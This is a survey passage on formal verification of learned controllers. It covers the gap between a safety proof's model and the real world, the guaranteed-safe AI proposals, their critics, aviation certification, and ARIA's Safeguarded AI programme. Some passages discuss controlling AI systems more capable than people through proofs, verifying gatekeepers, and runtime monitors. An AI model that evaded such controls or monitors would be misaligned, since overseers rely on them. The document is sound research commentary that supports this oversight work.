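Branch-and-bound verifiers also produce a reusable tree of the cases that settled the property. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how Ugare and colleagues (2023) use the old tree as a template for a network with the same structure and slightly different weights. In the running example, splitting on the spike's middle neuron exposed the narrow spike, and the same split still works if fine-tuning moves the spike from 0.9 to 0.905. The verifier checks every case again with the new weights, so an outdated tree may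 slow the search but cannot lead to a false proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to a series of similar questions about one network, starting each search from the final cases of the previous search.

The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records each *conflict*, a combination of active and inactive neurons that it has proved cannot lead to a violation, so that it can skip those cases in later queries. A conflict remains valid if the network is unchanged and the new query covers only part of the original input region, because removing inputs cannot create a violation. It may not remain valid if the input region grows, as it usually does after an environment shift. Cheng and Yan note the same limitation for the extra constraints that mixed-integer solvers add during a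 search.

### Repairing the policy and updating the model

If the new check finds a counterexample, engineers have to change the policy, the certificate or the claim. They usually retrain on the counterexample. Elsaleh and colleagues recorded such a loop between learner and verifier for a spacecraft-docking certificate, which generated 680 verification queries. On the 491 queries that required splitting the input region, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds and settled two queries that the ordinary method did not finish. The saving came from passing conflicts from a region to its pieces, but they could not be passed from one version of the certificate to the next because retraining changes the network.

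Henzinger and colleagues point out that their monitor could supply such a loop with counterexamples from the states the system actually visits. However, retraining may fail, as it did for the highway network.

When the dynamics have changed, engineers must first update the model before they can renew the proof. Suppose they find after the alarm that the gain of the vehicle in the running example now lies between 2.0 and 2.4. The policy u = −x fails the one-step check for this range. With u = −0.45x, the magnitude of the next state is at most a tenth of the current one plus the wind, so the region |x| ≤ 1.2 is invariant for gusts up to 1.08. A proof based on an invariant takes little work to renew, because engineers can keep the set and repeat only the one-step check.

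Measuring the new gain is harder than repeating the proof. If gusts may reach 0.3, one step with an action of size 0.5 determines the gain only to within ±0.6, and one with an action of size 0.1 only to within ±3. A fallback that keeps the vehicle near the middle of its lane with small steering actions therefore reveals little about how the vehicle would respond to harder steering. Larger test movements would reveal more, but they need room inside the region where the fallback is safe. Until the new proof is ready, the vehicle has to stay with the fallback, and the monitor has to check the fallback's assumptions instead of the policy's.

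## Whether a proof about a model supports a claim about the world

Engineers who rely on a safety proof make an inference that they rarely write out:

1. In every environment in E, the policy keeps the system out of the unsafe set U.
2. The real environment belongs to E.
3. Therefore, the policy keeps the real system out of U.

The inference is valid, and a verifier can establish line 1. Line 2, the *membership premise*, is a claim about actual roads, brakes and weather, and no proof can establish it.

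Engineers can try to derive the assumption from something more basic. To show that the vehicle in the running example has a gain between 0.25 and 0.75, they could calculate the gain from the mechanics of the steering and tyres. The calculation needs a figure for the tyres' grip, which comes from measurements of particular tyres on particular roads. The proof would then depend on an assumption about grip, which may be easier to test than the one about gain.

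Even the laws of physics are an assumption in such a proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), answers that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a proof can require the system to stay within them. For a proof about a car, wet roads and worn brakes are a much bigger concern than new physics.

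The membership premise holds if the model allows everything that happens on the drive, even if the model isn't a true description of the vehicle. Engineers can check this after the drive from accurate records, but beforehand they can only predict it.

The prediction becomes less secure as the drive gets longer. Suppose that at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of going wrong, given that it has been right so far. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

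(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 99.5 per cent for the 50 decisions of the cruise-control benchmark, but 2.7 per cent for an hour at ten decisions a second. Reaching 99 per cent for the hour would require an ε of about one in 3.6 million. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model does not necessarily lead to an accident.

### The case for stated assumptions

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems more capable than people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. Proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, one checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines long.

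Tegmark and Omohundro base part of this case on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. However, the theorem guarantees only a violation that the axioms allow, and the real world may not allow it. If the model for the running example permits gusts of up to 0.7, no proof of safety for five steps exists, but the vehicle is safe on a road where gusts never exceed 0.3. Similarly, a proof excludes violations only in environments that fit the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap between the axioms and the world among their open problems, since any model of a physical device is an approximation and someone has to bound its error.

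Dalrymple and colleagues build their proposal around the gap between the model and the world. Their "guaranteed safe" system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a broad environment model that covers everything relevant to safety that the AI system might affect. They want it to be auditable so that regulators and the public can dispute its assumptions before deployment. It also helps investigators after an accident. If the theorem is correct and the system still entered U, at least one stated assumption was false, and investigators can check each one. The highway study gives this argument some support, because a written specification exposed the problem with the simulator's "brake" action.

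Dalrymple and colleagues stress that testing depends on assumptions too. For example, a million miles of safe driving is weaker evidence that an autonomous car is safe once human drivers have learned to drive more aggressively around such cars.

But a test and a proof need different assumptions. A road test needs representative conditions, but nobody has to list what makes them representative. The verified racing-car policies crashed near reflective surfaces in a test that included reflections even though nobody had modelled them. An auditor reading the sensor model would have had to think of reflections unprompted. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but an auditor can easily overlook a missing one, so verified policies still need road tests.

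### Does the model have to be precise?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the most detailed criticism. Dickson observes that formal verification in industry mostly concerns software, not physical outcomes. Engineers used a verification tool on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. For AI systems in the physical world, Dickson expects verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

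Many closed-loop proofs fit that description, but a rough model can still support a correct guarantee if the proof allows for enough error. The highway proof, for example, needed only limits on the braking force. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For the car ahead, this means knowing how hard it can brake rather than predicting what its driver will do.

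Structural engineers work similarly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson draws the opposite lesson from structural engineering, that its models give estimates and not guarantees. Both are right, because engineers design a bridge to carry more than the expected load, and this margin absorbs errors in the estimate, as an uncertainty set does in a proof.

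A set wide enough to be certain of containing the environment's true behaviour may be too wide to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands a metre from a car's path and the model lets pedestrians step out at any moment at 2 metres per second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres before the pedestrian is in front of it, but needs about 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Unless the car can swerve, no policy is provably safe at that speed. A narrower model, which assumes that pedestrians look before they cross, would permit a proof, but the assumption would sometimes be false.

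The problem is far worse in biology. Dickson argues that judging whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence could harm people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A whole-body simulation would also need a starting state, and a map of a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

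A reader commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that the proposals address a narrower question. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens requires no model of the body. This reply answers Dickson's objection to one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but the objection still applies to another, a system that bounds the risk of harmful use for any given sequence. The list also offers no protection against a new pathogen.

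Dalrymple and colleagues also give two general replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a planner's model has to be good enough for one plan to succeed, while a proof needs a model that covers everything that might happen, in a form that people can audit. The second is that if no model is accurate enough to guarantee safety, then presumably nothing else can guarantee it either. That may be true, but other methods could still reduce the risk.

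### Harms outside the specification

Even when the membership premise holds, the proof shows only that the system avoids U. The vehicle in the running example could swerve from one edge of the safe region to the other at every step and still satisfy its specification. Calling it safe also requires assuming that U contains every serious harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is hard to achieve in open-ended settings. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph posted out of context, which misleads people but would pass a rule against false content.

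It is best to write the specification for the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can give a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", but the distance between a car and a pedestrian is a number, and a rule can set a minimum for it. This works when the harm is physical and measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to proof. However, people who test a system can also notice a harm that nobody specified, as a passenger would quickly notice a vehicle swerving.

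### Narrow and open-ended tasks

Most of these objections are much stronger for some tasks than for others. The table compares cruise control with judging whether any given new DNA sequence is dangerous.

| | Cruise control | Judging DNA sequences |
|---|---|---|
| State to measure | Positions and speeds of two cars | Condition of a human body |
| Laws of change | Mechanics, with measured braking limits | Biology that is largely unknown |
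| Harm | Distance below a minimum | Any illness or injury |
| Way to test the model | Braking runs on a track | Years of observation, often unethical |

For tasks like cruise control, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to help make cars and drones safer, but does not expect a proof that a car will never crash. Dalrymple and colleagues want a range of methods, including testing, and describe early, partial successes as useful in themselves.

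One of Dickson's objections does apply to narrow tasks. A customer who checks a proof still doesn't know whether it describes the machine in front of them, which may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. In the running example, a mechanic who fits more sensitive steering creates this problem. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous inspection. Aircraft already undergo regular inspections, so for them this is more an added expense than a refutation. The objection is more serious for an AI service that customers reach only over the internet, because they cannot inspect it at all.

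### Operating domains in certification

Certification makes the membership premise easier to handle by dividing it into parts. Developers declare an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They gather evidence that the system performs as required throughout that domain, and once it is in use, they monitor whether conditions leave the domain.

In the running example, the domain might be dry roads, inspected steering and crosswinds of up to 40 kilometres per hour. The proof's environment set E consists of gains between 0.25 and 0.75 and disturbances of up to 0.3. The membership premise then holds if the listed conditions always produce gains and disturbances within E and the vehicle stays within those conditions. Engineers can test the first requirement beforehand, and the operator can help to ensure the second, for example by keeping the vehicle parked during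 storms.

In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operating domain of a whole system from that of its machine-learning component. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work in a team with them. Fog, for instance, belongs in a description of where an aircraft may fly, but the relevant quantity for its camera network might be image contrast. EASA also asks whether the data for training and verification are complete and representative.

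Turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned component is a weak point. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on this step. An error here could mean that a proof is correct for the network's domain but the aircraft flies outside that domain.

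Evidence of coverage also requires many test drives. If engineers divide wind, temperature, tyre wear and load into five ranges each, they have 625 combinations. A 95 per cent conformal bound for each combination requires at least 19 random drives, or 11,875 in total, and these drives provide no direct evidence about other factors.

*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) proposes a framework for developing, simulating and monitoring operating domains. A domain monitor can check the wind against its declared limit, but it cannot detect a change in a condition that the domain doesn't declare. Assumption monitors can detect some of those changes.

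For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full rulebook inside the domain and a smaller set of core rules outside it. A backup system would maintain the core rules, and its proof would make weaker assumptions about the environment.

European rules for learned controllers are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

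EASA's draft guidance covers more kinds of systems than the rules do. Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent. A policy that imitates a conventional controller is trained by supervised learning, so the first proposal could cover it if the policy assists or works with a person. So far, only the draft guidance covers policies trained by reinforcement learning.

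### The Safeguarded AI programme

Since mid-2024, the British research agency ARIA has funded a programme called Safeguarded AI to put the guaranteed-safe approach into practice. Dalrymple led it until Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took over. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

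Both parts of the plan have changed. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without its help. Ammann (2026) writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million went instead to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

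The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The membership premise is easier to defend here than in control, because a program's text is a formal object and processors usually execute it as specified. The premise can still fail, however, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

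The programme has plans for control problems but no results in its May 2026 thesis. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that together meet a certified specification, and lists medical devices, robots and aircraft among the possible uses. The most impressive physical example in the thesis comes from an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs concerned the security of the software, so they are not evidence that a model of the helicopter's flight was accurate.

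The dispute over what AI can contribute has also changed. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson accepted that it would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would help as much with modelling the world. Ammann now expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is funding tools for that audit, including some to find hidden assumptions and check whether observations fit the model.
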